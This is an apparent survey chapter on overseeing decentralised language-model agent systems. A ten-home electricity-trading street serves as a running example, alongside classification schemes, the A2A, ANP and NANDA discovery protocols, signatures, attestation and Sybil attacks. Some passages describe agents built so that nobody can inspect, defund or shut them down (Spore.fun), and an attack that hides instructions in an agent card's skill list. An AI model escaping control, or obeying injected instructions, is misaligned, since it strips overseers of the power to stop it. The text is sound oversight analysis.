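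Symphony's broadcasts and scores look much like this, but an agent in Symphony reports how suitable it is and takes the work it gets. Agents with separate owners can refuse, ask for more money or bluff. In a report on the agent platform *Fetch.ai*, Wooldridge, Bagoly and colleagues (2025) describe a standard case in which two agents discover that some of their tasks overlap, and each would do best if the other did all the shared work. Researchers designed negotiation procedures for such cases, with mathematical guarantees that the result would be fair even if one agent had a faster computer.

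Those guarantees depend on agents being rational in a precisely defined sense, and language models may not be. Wooldridge and colleagues also find that recent work on language-model agents has mostly ignored this research.

Negotiation between language models is fast enough for some uses. *Symbiotic Agents* (2025) reports tests of agents for managing communications networks. Most models reached agreement in two to five rounds, which took 10 to 48 seconds, mostly spent running the models. Combining GPT-4o with a conventional optimisation program reduced its average error from 9.0 to 0.6 megabits per second, so it may be wise to leave the arithmetic to ordinary software. Two open models with about 70 billion parameters matched this accuracy, but each needed more than 40 gigabytes of memory, far more than a household gateway has.

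Each contract in a market ends separately, so the market never finishes as a whole. The parties to a contract hold its record, and agents that trade directly don't see deals they aren't part of. In an auction, an auctioneer, like those in HOMEBOTS, sees its whole market, but the market can stop if the auctioneer fails.

### Local rules

In a local-rule design, each agent reacts only to its neighbours or surroundings, and the group's behaviour results from those reactions. Baran's network is an early example, although its stations were not AI agents. Without a map of the network, each station used its own traffic record to forward messages along the link that looked fastest. When a station failed, the change in traffic led its neighbours to use other routes.

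Designers of AI systems often cite ant colonies as a model for dividing work without a central server, but language-model systems rarely rely on local rules alone. *Fortytwo* (2025), for example, describes a peer-to-peer system inspired by ants, but its agents also judge each other's answers, and a weighted ranking combines those judgements.

Simple rules can also produce a bad result when many agents follow them. The HOMEBOTS water heaters, for example, would create a new peak in demand if each chose the cheapest hour. No heater observes the whole group, and an inspector who checked them one by one would find each working correctly. Only somebody who measured the whole street's consumption would notice the peak. A random delay in each heater would spread the load, but every manufacturer would have to include it.

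### Counting messages on the street

Suppose each of the ten homes must receive every other home's offer before the next half-hour slot. If one home acts as the hub, the other nine send it their offers and it sends each of them a combined list, which makes 18 messages. If each home instead sends its offer directly to the other nine, that makes 90. In general, direct exchange among n agents takes n(n − 1) messages, a formula Mao and colleagues also give.

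The homes could also form three groups by gateway manufacturer, with four, three and three members. The seven ordinary members send messages to their leaders, the three leaders send messages to each other, and the leaders then reply to their members. That takes 7 + 6 + 7 = 20 messages.

A fourth possibility is for each home to message only a few others, which pass on what they receive. If the homes form a ring and each messages the home on either side, they send 20 messages per round. An offer takes five rounds to reach the opposite side, for a total of 100 messages. Three partners per home work better. If the ten homes are connected as a Petersen graph, in which each point has three partners and reaches the other six through them, every offer reaches every home in two rounds of 30 messages each.

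| Arrangement | Messages | Steps | Messages the busiest home sends or receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hub | 18 | 2 | 18 |
| Three local leaders | 20 | 3 | 10 |
| Three partners each | 60 | 2 | 12 |
| Ring | 100 | 5 | 20 |
| Everyone to everyone | 90 | 1 | 18 |

The hub needs the fewest messages in total, but if it fails, nobody gets a list. If one home fails in the three-partner arrangement, the remaining nine stay connected and need at most one extra round. In the ring, the same failure leaves a line of nine homes, and an offer can take eight rounds to cross it. A shared workspace doesn't avoid this traffic, because copying each of the ten entries to the nine other gateways takes 90 messages unless neighbours pass them on.

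A few extra rounds of messages add little delay if the gateways only forward offers, but much more if a language model has to read and answer each message. Mitra, Kaswan and Ulukus (2024) measured this delay in *Distributed Mixture-of-Agents for Edge Inference with Large Language Models*. In their system, a device sends a question to a few randomly chosen peers and merges their answers with its own. With the same model on all four devices, the average delay was 94 seconds without peers, 330 seconds with one, 485 with two and 579 with three. The answer-quality score rose from 22 to 40 per cent with two peers and hardly changed with the third. The quality figures are rough because they come from only ten questions.

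The delay grows because every device also works on other devices' questions. If each device asks *k* peers, and *M* is the number of times this consultation is repeated, each device performs (*k* + 1)*M* + 1 model runs for every question of its own. Mitra and colleagues show that the queues stay under control if

α × ((*k* + 1)*M* + 1) × λ < 1

where α is the average time for one run and λ is the rate at which each user asks questions. On the street, suppose that a run takes one minute and each home asks one question per half-hour slot. Consulting three peers once takes up 5 minutes of every gateway's time, and consulting all nine takes 11. Both fit into the slot. When devices differ, the slowest one sets the limit, so one old gateway could hold up the other nine.

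### What the tests ran on

Few of these systems have run on anything like ten household gateways.

| System | Agents tested | Models and machines |
|---|---|---|
| Symphony-Coord | Teams of 3 to 5, chosen from up to 100 in one test | Large models, including GPT-5-nano, which runs only in data centres |
| Symphony | 3 in the main tests | 7-billion-parameter models on three servers with six gaming graphics cards |
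| AgentNet | 3 to 9 | Models that the software called over the internet |
| Responsibility mechanism | 16 in the main tests | One data-centre graphics processor per agent, or GPT-5.4 from its provider |
| DeLM | 2 or 4 | Coding tools that mostly used the largest commercial models |
| Distributed Mixture-of-Agents | 4 | Open models with at least 70 billion parameters |

Symphony comes closest, since its servers used consumer hardware and communicated partly over the public internet. Coordination added less than 5 per cent to the models' running time. Each model in the distributed Mixture-of-Agents would need at least 35 gigabytes of memory even at four bits per parameter, so "edge" refers to the intended setting rather than the hardware.

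The accuracy figures also need care because, as Nechepurenko and Shuvalov point out, the systems being compared often differ in tools, information or computing time as well as in design. When they compared five ways of coordinating the same model with the same tools on 100 forecasting questions, no difference between any two designs was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. AgentNet's lead of two questions in 100 is therefore weak evidence for peer-to-peer coordination. The responsibility mechanism's lead of 18.7 points on Claw-Eval is much harder to attribute to chance, because all the methods had the same tools and budgets and the researchers ran each three times.

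There is even less evidence about lost devices. Guan and colleagues simulated agent failures, and Nguyen and colleagues used tasks in which tools returned errors. Neither experiment shows what happens when someone unplugs a gateway halfway through a job.

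## How existing schemes classify decentralised agent systems

Agents can divide work through local leaders, peers, shared workspaces, markets or local rules. Systems that divide work in the same way can still differ in where they run, who owns them and whose rules apply, so researchers have proposed classifications that start from those questions instead, including four in 2026. Tian and colleagues sort systems by how the agents coordinate and where they run, Moghaddam and colleagues by the kinds of system that researchers have built, and Reid and colleagues by the rules that the agents' operators share. In *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, Hu and Rong (2026) examine how far each of six layers of a system has moved beyond anyone's control.

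An overseer needs to know what people can see of a system, who can stop it and whether anyone could trace a bad outcome to its cause. Some classes, such as "swarm" or "federated", are much more helpful than others in working this out.

### Who directs whom

The older schemes borrow their categories from human organisations. *A survey of multi-agent organizational paradigms* (Horling and Lesser, 2005) covers nine: hierarchies, holarchies, coalitions, teams, congregations, societies, federations, markets and matrix organisations. A coalition forms for one purpose and then dissolves, a holarchy nests groups inside larger groups, and an agent in a matrix organisation can answer to several managers. The survey compares the strengths and weaknesses of each type, because earlier research had shown that organisational design can measurably affect performance.

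The ten homes are a market in this scheme. If homes 8, 9 and 10 pooled their batteries for one evening to sell a larger block of power, they would also be a coalition. Neither label helps an overseer much. A stock exchange is also a market, but it has an operator that can halt trading, while the ten homes have no such operator.

*A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues that a hierarchy avoids some of the indecision that can occur in a team of equals, because it settles which agent guides which and what channels they use. This argument is about coordination among agents, and a clear chain of command gives a person control only if that person has access to the agent at the top.

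Tian and colleagues reduce the organisational forms to three. In a hierarchy, an orchestrator directs the other agents. In a swarm, agents deal with each other directly, without a single controller. In a graph, a map of permitted links determines which agents may contact which others, and under what conditions. Each form can run in the cloud or at the edge, which makes six classes.

They recommend swarms or graphs for the edge, because phones, laptops and robots are already in different places and each has different information. For the near future they lean towards graphs, because a graph limits which agents can contact each other and makes the traffic easier to observe. In a swarm, several agents can end up responsible for the same thing, messages can flood the network, and partial solutions can conflict.

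The edge half of this scheme is mostly a forecast. Tian and colleagues name existing systems in all three cloud classes, such as Salesforce's Agentforce for hierarchies and LangGraph for graphs. For the three edge classes, they say only what each form would suit, although elsewhere they cite the distributed Mixture-of-Agents and robot swarms as early examples.

"Swarm" is also a very broad class, covering peers, markets, local rules and probably shared workspaces. These are quite different for an overseer, because a shared workspace has a common record and a private sale doesn't.

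*Balancing Autonomy and Alignment* (Händler, 2023) focuses instead on how far agents organise themselves and how far human intentions constrain them. It divides decisions among users, agents, and the architects who build rules into the system. On the street, a household might tell its agent to keep 2 kilowatt-hours for the morning, the maker might set a rule against draining the battery below 10 per cent, and the agent would decide when to sell the rest. This division shows whom to approach if the agent sells too much.

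Händler based the underlying model on early agent frameworks such as AutoGPT and LangChain. In this model, a user sets a goal, agents split it into tasks, and a last step merges their work into one result. An activity log records the relevant actions. The model describes a single household reasonably well, but not the street, which has ten users with partly conflicting goals, no merged result and no common log.

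The two schemes also differ on MetaGPT, a well-known research project in which agents take roles from a software company, such as project manager and engineer. Tian and colleagues list it as a swarm. Händler uses it as an example of a strict process with predefined agents, a fixed sequence of actions and a definite end. An overseer would expect either unpredictable exchanges between equals or something close to an assembly line, depending on which scheme they relied on.

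### What researchers have built

Moghaddam and colleagues started from published systems. They searched four databases for papers whose full text mentioned language-model agents, cloud or edge computing, and at least one of architecture, deployment or orchestration. The search ran to March 2026 and returned 831 different records. They cut these to 74 by screening titles and abstracts, then to 43 by reading the full texts.

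Moghaddam and colleagues followed citations and added two more papers, one on a fine-tuning method and one a survey. Neither meets their inclusion criteria, but they kept both because three of the mapped systems build on them, and they disclosed the exception. They then assigned each study to one architecture family based on its main contribution, and a second author checked every assignment. They didn't calculate how often two coders agreed, but they published the coding so that others can.

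| Architecture family | What the studies have in common | Studies | Tested on physical hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised teams at the edge | Agents with fixed roles run close to the sensors | 7 | 7 |
| Planner and workers | A planner splits a goal and delegates the parts | 9 | 3 |
| Small local and large cloud models | The local model handles routine steps and the cloud model the hard ones | 10 | 8 |
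| Federated adaptation | Several devices share the work of adapting a model | 5 | 3 |
| Infrastructure | Communication, memory, scheduling or security for agents | 14 | 8 |

Of the 45 studies, 29 used physical hardware, 2 used production data, 12 relied on simulations or datasets, and 2 had no experiments. The planner-and-worker family, which is meant to coordinate whole networks and factories, has the fewest hardware studies relative to its size.

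The same studies also fall into six deployment patterns. Seven run everything locally, ten start at the edge and send hard cases to the cloud, and sixteen spread tasks over devices, edge servers and the cloud. Five share the adaptation of a model among devices. Three concentrate on keeping agents reachable, or their memory intact, when devices move or lose their connection. The last seven have gates that check policy, safety or permission before the system acts. (Five studies fit two patterns and two fit none.)

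The gated pattern is the most interesting of the six for oversight because every system in it has a point at which an action can be refused. The other five patterns mostly describe where the work happens. One gated system, designed for factories, checks each proposed action against policy, risk and the equipment's capabilities, then tries it on a simulated copy of the plant. It also includes human review.

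These systems are hard to evaluate. Only six studies released code or data, and only 15 measured the effect of removing a component, so for most systems outsiders cannot tell how much the planner or the gate contributed. Moghaddam and colleagues also found no agreement on how to audit a decision that passes through a device, an edge server and the cloud.

None of the 45 studies reorganised its team of agents while the system was running. Overseers can list the members of a fixed team in advance and inspect each one. But the street's membership changes whenever a household unplugs its gateway or buys a new one, and the studies don't show how their designs would handle such changes. Even the three studies on reachability and memory didn't test the conditions that motivate them, such as an intermittent connection.

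### How many have no coordinator

The published coding for the map of multi-agent systems at the edge doesn't record whether each system has a coordinator, so it gives only an upper limit on how many work without one.

At least 18 of the 45 systems have some kind of coordinator, so at most 27 have none. The 18 are the nine planner-and-worker systems, eight from the deployment pattern that spreads tasks through schedulers or orchestrators, and one industrial system that places its specialised models under a central control program.

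The true figure is probably much lower. Two of the 27, the fine-tuning method and the survey, aren't agent systems. Nine more combine local and cloud models, with rules for when to hand work from one to the other, so they mainly involve choosing a model rather than bargaining among equals. Of the remaining 16, the most likely candidates are COALESCE, a simulation in which agents outsource tasks to other parties' agents based on cost, reputation and risk, and MemIndex, in which agents negotiate over shared memory. Their short descriptions don't establish whether either still has a central component.

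Symphony, AgentNet, DeLM and the distributed Mixture-of-Agents are all missing from the 45 papers that Moghaddam and colleagues reviewed, partly because they accepted only peer-reviewed work on deployment across cloud, edge and sensors. The evidence is therefore split between systems tested on edge hardware, which mostly have a coordinator or a link to the cloud, and systems without an orchestrator, which have mostly run on servers.

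### Who sets the rules

Reid and colleagues ignore the arrangement of agents and look at the people and organisations behind them. Their three tiers depend on the minimum governance that any two interacting agents have in common:

- Singular governance: one organisation governs every agent and can change or stop them all.
- Federated governance: several organisations each govern their own agents but accept a common framework, such as a contract or a marketplace's terms.
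- Open environments: no common framework exists, and any shared standards are voluntary.

An "organisation" can be a company, a division or a single team, as long as it has its own governing authority. Trust has a different basis in each tier. Under singular governance, the organisation knows where every agent came from. Under federated governance, participants rely on the framework's assurances about each other. In an open environment, an agent has to verify everything itself or treat the other side as untrustworthy.

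The federated tier covers very different arrangements. The participants may write the rules together, or a single mediator may impose them, and their interests may coincide or conflict. Tesla's Autobidder, which trades power for the Hornsdale battery in South Australia, is one of the examples and is similar to the street. It has competitors, as home 4 does, but it bids in a market whose rules every bidder must accept.

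An agent's tier depends on how it is used, not on its software. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, appears in all three tiers. It is under singular governance when a company uses it on its own code, under federated governance when contributors to an open-source project use it under the project's rules, and in an open environment when it calls outside services that nobody has vetted.

This makes the tiers realistic, but it also means a system's tier can change. Reid and colleagues write that an organisation enters a tier through its own deployment decisions. They also warn that a company may believe it is running a closed customer-service system when a customer has sent their own agent to interact with it. The company then has an unknown agent in its system without having decided anything. An overseer therefore can't rely on the tier assigned at launch and has to check it again whenever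 new parties can connect.

Hu and Rong analyse what an agent consists of and who can get at each part. They place it on a range from centralised to decentralised on six layers:

1. Model: from one that only selected partners can use, through open weights, to altered copies that nobody can recall.
2. Training: from a company's own data centre to a public network of strangers' computers. INTELLECT-2, with 32 billion parameters, is an example of the latter.
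3. Compute: from a commercial cloud, through a phone or gateway, to open markets where anyone can rent out a machine. At the far end, sealed hardware hides the agent even from the machine's administrator.
4. Harness, the software that turns a model into an agent: from a version that the provider controls, through open-source programs such as OpenClaw, to software that alters itself.
5. Identity: from a named person to an agent with no traceable principal.
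6. Ownership: from one person or company with full control, through shared control, to an agent that nobody can override.

They discuss money separately. It matters because cutting off an agent's funds stops it only if somebody else is paying for its computing.

Spore.fun, which Hu and Rong had studied earlier, is close to the decentralised end on most layers. Its agents issue their own cryptocurrency tokens, pay for sealed hardware on an open market and produce offspring with slightly different behaviour, and they have reached five generations. According to Hu and Rong, even the people who launched the agents cannot inspect them, seize their funds or shut them down.

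Most systems are far less extreme, but Hu and Rong argue that partial decentralisation on several layers adds up, because someone who loses access on one layer can move to another. If a cloud company bans an agent, its operator can run it on a gateway, and if a provider withdraws a model, the operator can switch to an open one. Hu and Rong conclude that governance can fail either because nobody can identify a responsible party or because that party cannot change the running system.

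### The ten homes in each scheme

The street shows how differently the four schemes from 2026 can describe one system.

| Scheme | Class of the ten homes | Where the fit is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | Swarm, at the edge | The class would be the same if the homes followed fixed rules and never bargained |
| Moghaddam and colleagues | Specialised team at the edge, running only locally | All ten agents do the same job, for different owners |
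| Reid and colleagues | Open environment | The neighbours know each other, and no organisation governs any of the agents |
| Hu and Rong | Model: open weights. Training: centralised. Compute: edge. Harness: mostly under the maker's control. Identity: known household. Ownership: one household per agent | The layers describe one agent at a time |

The open tier extends what Reid and colleagues wrote. They assume that an organisation governs at least one of the agents, and they leave dealings between consumers' agents to future work. If each household counts as a governing unit, the street belongs in the open tier because no agreement binds the ten households.

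Even if each maker wrote trading rules for its own gateways, the tier would stay the same, because it depends on the minimum across all pairs of homes. Only 12 of the 45 pairs among the ten homes share a maker: six among maker A's four homes, and three each among those of makers B and C. The other 33 pairs would still have no rules in common.

The open tier combines two conditions, a lack of common rules and uncertainty about who the other party is. The street meets only the first, so it differs from the open internet that Reid and colleagues have in mind. The residents of home 9 know who lives in home 4 and can knock on the door.

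The schemes disagree most about how decentralised the street is. Tian and colleagues consider the connections between agents, and they place edge swarms like this one as far from a central server as a system can get. Hu and Rong consider who is responsible for each agent. Their layers put the street near the centralised end for identity and ownership, because every agent has a known owner who can switch it off.

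Some of the confusion comes from the word "federated". Reid and colleagues use it for organisations under common rules, and Moghaddam and colleagues use it in the machine-learning sense. In their survey, Horling and Lesser use it for systems in which each group of agents deals with outsiders through a representative. A purchaser who asks for a "federated" system could receive any of the three kinds.

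### What an overseer can learn from a class

One way to judge the schemes is to change the street in ways that matter to an overseer and check whether its class changes. If the class stays the same, an overseer who knows only the class would not know about the change.

| Change to the street | Effect on oversight | Tian | Moghaddam | Reid | Hu and Rong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home 1 starts to match all offers | Trading now has one place to watch and to stop | Changes | Probably changes | Same | Same |
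| One company buys and runs all ten gateways | One operator can read every record and stop every agent | Same | Same | Changes | Same |
| The households agree on common rules, a shared log and a power to suspend agents | Trades become easier to trace and the group can stop an agent | Same | Changes if software checks the rules before each trade | Changes | Changes |
| The makers seal the gateways against inspection | Households can no longer examine their own agents | Same | Same | Same | Changes |
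| One maker takes over the other two and merges the update servers | One update can repair or break all ten agents | Same | Same | Same | Same |

The tiers are most useful for showing who can stop a system and trace its actions. Under singular governance, one organisation has the authority to stop every agent and access to all the records, though it may struggle to reconstruct an outcome that several agents produced together. Under federated governance, each organisation holds only its own part of the record. Reid and colleagues explain that combining these records requires common identities and a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. In an open environment, no party can require every agent to carry an identity, and an operator can stop only its own agents.

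But a tier indicates who is entitled to act, not whether they can. The tiers leave out location, so a company's swarm in one data centre and its fleet of warehouse robots both count as singular governance, even though the robots are harder to stop.

Hu and Rong's layers are better for examining a single agent. No other scheme accounts for the sealed gateways, and the ownership layer shows directly whether anybody can override the agent. The layers don't reflect the company's purchase of the street, because an agent with one owner is classified the same way whether that owner has one agent or ten. After the purchase, the company could stop the trading with one decision, whereas ten households would have had to act separately.

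The street suggests that a partly decentralised system can still be governed. It has open weights and runs on edge devices, but every household is known and can switch off its agent. Identity and ownership are therefore the layers to check first. The other four layers show how easily the street could become harder to govern. For example, the household in home 4 could copy its agent's open model to a rented machine under a false name, which would be impossible if the model ran only in its provider's data centre.

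When a system gains a central matcher, its classification changes under Tian and colleagues' scheme but not under the tiers or the layers. If a system is classed as a hierarchy, an overseer knows to look for an orchestrator, where most of the activity will be visible and easiest to stop. In a graph, the permitted links show which channels to watch, provided that the software enforces those links. The classification does not establish whether the overseer has any right to inspect those channels.

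The architecture families are the least useful for oversight. Moghaddam and colleagues designed them to describe a body of research and do not claim that one architecture is better than another. Their proposed checklist for future studies would help an overseer more, because it covers how agents prove their identity, which tools they may use, where a human has to approve an action and whether the system keeps an audit log.

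The merged update server does not change the street's class in any of the four schemes. Hu and Rong's harness layer shows that a maker influences each gateway, but not that the same maker influences all ten. Reid and colleagues treat a shared model as a risk factor because agents built on it tend to make the same mistakes, but this factor does not affect the tier. An overseer who has applied all four schemes still needs to ask which suppliers the agents share.

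## How agents find and identify one another

AgentNet and the responsibility mechanism both rely on a directory of agents. Their developers could write the directory because they ran all the agents. Nobody runs all the agents on the street, so somebody has to compile the directory, and each agent has to verify who sent the messages it receives.

### From a name to an open channel

Suppose home 9 buys a new gateway whose agent knows none of the neighbours. Before it can trade with home 4, it has to:

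1. learn that home 4's agent exists and where to reach it
2. get a message through two home routers
3. read a description of what the agent offers
4. open an encrypted channel and check who is at the other end.

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, is the standard with the most backing. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes how it works. An agent publishes a card, a short file at a fixed path on its web domain. The card lists the agent's name, its skills, how to log in and its addresses in order of preference. Another agent downloads the card, picks the first address whose message format it supports and sends a task. It usually gets back a task number for tracking the work. A2A does not reveal the other agent's model, memory or tools.

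This procedure assumes that the agent receiving the task has a web address that others can reach. A2A Protocol's *Agent Discovery in A2A* uses a smart thermostat with its own domain name as an example, but few household devices have their own domain name. A home router gives each device a private address, such as 192.168.1.20, which works only inside the house. The router normally discards an incoming message unless a device in the house has recently contacted the sender. If homes 4 and 9 both have such routers, neither home's agent can make first contact with the other.

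The usual solution is hole punching. Both gateways contact a helper server on the public internet, which gives each one the public address and port number that the other's router is using. The gateways then send messages to each other at the same time, so each router treats the incoming message as a reply and lets it in. This fails with routers that use a new port number for every destination. The gateways then have to send their encrypted traffic through a relay, so agents described as communicating directly may still depend on a server run by someone else.

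A gateway that only sends out tasks has an easier job because it can poll for the result, which works even behind a firewall that blocks all incoming connections, as Ghumare points out. It can also request a callback, but under A2A's rules agents should refuse to call private addresses, because an attacker could use such calls to reach machines inside someone else's network. This rule would cause problems on the street if the gateways traded over a local link during an internet outage, since they would probably be using private addresses.

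### One registry, several registries or a shared directory

Ten homes hardly need a registry, because each household could enter its nine neighbours' addresses by hand. That makes 90 entries in total, nine of which would need changing whenever a home replaced its gateway. Larger or less stable groups need some kind of directory.

With a central registry, one operator decides which agents to list and who may search. For example, a user needs a viewing permission to look up an agent in Google's registry, according to Google Cloud's *Call an agent using its registry A2A endpoint*. A central registry is convenient for a company that wants to track its agents. The operator can remove a dangerous agent from every search at once, but it can also remove a competitor's agent.

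Several registries can also share the work. *ARD Specification* (Bu, Guha and Smith, 2026) proposes that publishers describe their agents and tools on their own domains, and that linked registries collect the descriptions and answer searches. If one registry refuses a publisher, another can still list it. The proposal is at an early stage. Lasn tested one registry in September 2026 (*I added Agentic Resource Discovery to 0xinsider*). A search by name found his website but returned entries the registry had written instead of the nine he had published. A registry can therefore misdescribe an agent as well as leave it out.

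The third option is to spread the directory over the peers. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* cites the example of AGNTCY's directory, which uses a method called Kademlia. Every peer has a number, and a formula turns each directory entry into a number of the same kind. The peers with the numbers closest to the entry's number store the entry. To find it, an agent asks the closest peer it knows, which refers it to a closer one, and so on. Each referral roughly halves the remaining distance, so a search takes about 20 referrals among a million peers and three or four among ten homes.

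No operator can delete an entry from a peer-to-peer directory. But a new peer has to know at least one existing member before it can look anything up, and the software usually comes with a list of starting addresses that its developer maintains. A party that joins under many names can also surround an entry with its own peers and withhold it.

Agents are listed in many separate registries. HOL's *State of AI Agents* (2026) counted 104,504 entries across 15 registries in March 2026. The largest held 35 per cent of them, so an overseer who searched only one registry would miss most of the agents.

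### What a signature proves

Agents usually prove their identity with a pair of keys, two linked numbers that a program generates together. The agent keeps the private key secret and shares the public key openly. It uses the private key to compute a signature for a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches. If someone changes even one character of the signed message, the check fails.

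A draft proposal from an open World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) community group shows how an agent could log in this way. It builds on the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), an open-source project started in 2024. The agent signs a random number, the time, the name of the service it is contacting and its own identifier. The service looks up the agent's public key, checks the signature and returns an access token for later requests. Because the signature covers the service's name, home 6 can't reuse home 9's login message to pose as home 9 elsewhere. The random number helps the service recognise a copy of an earlier request.

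A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed the message and that nobody has changed it since. The signature doesn't show which model produced the message, who the agent's principal is or whether the agent is honest. Home 4 sold the same 3 kilowatt-hours twice, and both sales had valid signatures. A thief who copied the key from home 4's gateway could also sign as home 4.

Agents can sign their cards too. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* (2026) advertises signed cards as "cryptographic identity verification", but Ghumare explains that a signature only protects the card from alteration, and the recipient still has to decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key. In one attack, someone copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address, so that tasks go to the attacker. Checking the signature against the trusted organisation's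 key prevents this. It doesn't help when attackers sign their own card and hide instructions in its list of skills, because the recipient's model may read and follow them.

### Identifiers, credentials and attestation

A decentralised identifier is a name that its holder links to a public key without needing a certificate authority's approval. In Biometric Update's *KYA emerges as essential tool to ensure agentic AI is trustworthy* (2026), the identity specialist Kaliya Young contrasts such identifiers with phone numbers, domain names and email addresses, which all come from a hierarchy. Home 9 can check that today's seller controls the same identifier as yesterday's, but the identifier doesn't reveal who the seller is.

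Some of these identifiers still depend on a hierarchy. ANP identifiers contain a domain name. For example, did:wba:agent.example.com:alice leads to a file on agent.example.com that holds Alice's public key. Whoever controls the domain can replace the key and pose as Alice. ANP (2026) also offers identifiers under its own domain, awiki.ai, and a household that uses one depends on that domain's owner. *AGTP Web3 Bridge Specification* (Hood, 2026) describes tying identity to a blockchain address instead. No domain owner can reassign such an address, but a household that loses its private key may have nobody to ask for a new one.

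A delegated credential is a signed statement that an agent may do certain things for someone. A household could sign one that lets its agent sell up to 5 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day until the end of the month. The credential proves that the household's key authorised those sales, but not that the agent will stay within the limit, so buyers would need to check how much the agent has already sold that day.

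The link to the principal is easy to lose when one agent passes work to another. The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* reports that the data company Eon found A2A does not carry the identity of the person who made a request. Adding that identity to every message would expose it to more agents. IETF's *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), a draft for agent cards, lets an agent disclose only some of the facts an issuer has signed. With a credential like this, home 9 could prove it is on the street without revealing its house number.

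Remote attestation provides evidence of what software a machine has loaded. When a gateway starts, a protected chip records a fingerprint of the software the gateway loads, which can include the model's weights. The chip signs the fingerprint with a key its manufacturer installed, and a neighbour compares it with the fingerprint of an approved version. A match shows that a genuine chip recorded that version, but not that the version is safe or that the battery readings it receives are true.

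Attestation also requires trust in the chip's manufacturer and in whoever approves versions. On a gateway with an open-weight model, attestation would flag a household that had fixed a bug just as it would flag one that had removed a safeguard.

### A2A, ANP and NANDA in 2026

A2A is the most mature of the three main projects. Its first stable version came out in March 2026, and in August the project joined the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) lists more than 150 supporting organisations and built-in support from the cloud services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

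Far fewer organisations publish usable cards. Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, checked 20,185 working web hosts from a catalogue of companies that offer software interfaces. Only 65 providers had a card. Ten of the cards fully met the standard, and another 41 had serious structural errors. Some cards led to a server that offers tools, because their publishers wanted a standard way to describe a service and did not plan to exchange tasks with other agents. A later count from the same catalogue, *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, found 421 providers with cards and 258 correct cards, a big improvement, although the catalogue may also have grown. Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, reported in November that 5 of 22 AI firms use the protocol.

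ANP's Community Group draft is much less complete, with placeholders for its introduction, design goals and architecture. NANDA, short for Networked AI Agents in a Decentralized Architecture, is an open research project that began at MIT. According to AI Engineer (2026), NANDA's leaders want to give agents what the open web gives documents, including a way to find each other across companies' platforms. *Beyond DNS* describes a small index that points to each agent's AgentFacts, a signed description of its addresses and abilities. An agent that changes address can update this description without changing its index entry. HOL counted 2,702 agents in NANDA's registry, under 3 per cent of HOL's total.

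| | A2A | ANP | NANDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to find an agent | Card on a known domain, a registry or manual entry | List on a known domain or a search service | Index that points to AgentFacts |
| Evidence of identity | Optional signature on the card, plus a login method that each agent chooses | Key in a file on the identifier's domain | Signed AgentFacts and credentials |
| Shared services still needed | Domain names, web certificates and any registry | Domain names, web certificates and any search service | The index and the issuers of credentials |

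All three still need at least one central service. A2A comes closest to doing without one if the households on the street enter the addresses by hand, but then it doesn't help them find a new neighbour.

### The eleventh home

After the double sale, the neighbours stop trading with home 4. Its household then generates a new pair of keys in about a second, and an agent named "home 11" joins the street. There is no eleventh home, but the agent's signatures are valid and it has no bad record. This is the Sybil problem, in which one party poses as many agents. On Moltbook, registering under many names was routine.

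In a Sybil attack, which the computer scientist John Douceur named in 2002, one party poses as several. Douceur showed that without a central authority to certify identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic conditions, such as all participants having nearly equal resources. Remedies therefore either bring back some authority or make false identities harder to create without ruling them out.

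In a vouching system, existing members vouch for newcomers. If a newcomer needs two vouchers and home 4 is a dishonest member, home 4 has to fool only one neighbour to get a fake home 11 admitted. Homes 4 and 11 can then vouch for a fake home 12 without fooling anyone else. If each member may vouch only once, home 4 has to fool another neighbour for every further fake. Biometric Update describes a blockchain version from the company Billions, in which others publish statements about an agent, but such statements are worth little if fake agents wrote them.

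A deposit makes fakes cost money. Suppose electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour and home 11 sells the same imaginary 3 kilowatt-hours to all nine of home 4's neighbours. It collects $5.40 per half-hour slot (9 × 3 × $0.20), so it recovers a $10 deposit in two slots. If the buyers pay at once and compare records only the next morning, home 11 collects $43.20 over an evening of eight slots. To deter this, the deposit would have to be about $43.20, the income from 72 honest sales of that size, which would put off many real households. Holding payments until delivery would work better, but somebody would have to hold the money and confirm the delivery.

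Verification ties each agent to a person or device. Checking identity documents stops one person from registering a hundred agents, but the checker collects sensitive data and may turn away people without papers. Device attestation avoids these problems. Each fake agent needs its own genuine gateway, so creating a thousand is expensive, though creating one is not.

The electricity meter is a better device for the residents to check. The grid company installs one in each home, and a meter that signed its readings would show both that a home exists and how much power it supplied. Home 11 would have no meter. The residents could also count the front doors, but agents that meet over the internet have no equivalent check.

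### Who issues the identifiers

The main argument for agent identifiers is that people cannot investigate, warn about or exclude an agent that changes its name at will. Reid and colleagues say their proposed controls depend on missing infrastructure, including agent identity standards. An identifier that the household could not easily replace would let the neighbours connect home 11's offers with home 4's record and complain to the right household. An issuer able to withdraw the identifier would also have a way to stop the agent from trading.

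But somebody has to issue these identifiers, and the issuer can refuse to give a household one. If the street accepts only gateways that their makers have certified, maker A could exclude a household for altering its model, or maker B could charge for each renewal. The makers would then have the kind of power over households that Anthropic had over OpenClaw users. A permanent identifier would also let neighbours, or the issuer, link all of a household's trades to each other.

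Creating their own identifiers lets people avoid the gatekeeper, but it also lets home 11 avoid it. Whether to use a gatekeeper depends on whether fake agents or wrongful refusals would do more harm. For 60-cent trades between neighbours, self-made identifiers with limited vouching are probably enough, because the losses are small and the residents know each other. An agent that can move large sums or switch off other people's equipment should need stronger proof of who is behind it.

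Accepting several issuers would reduce each one's power. A household that maker A refuses could then ask the grid company or two neighbours to certify its agent. But anyone setting up a fake home would go to the least careful issuer, so the street would have to agree on which issuers to accept.

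## Whether a group of peers can agree and catch its errors

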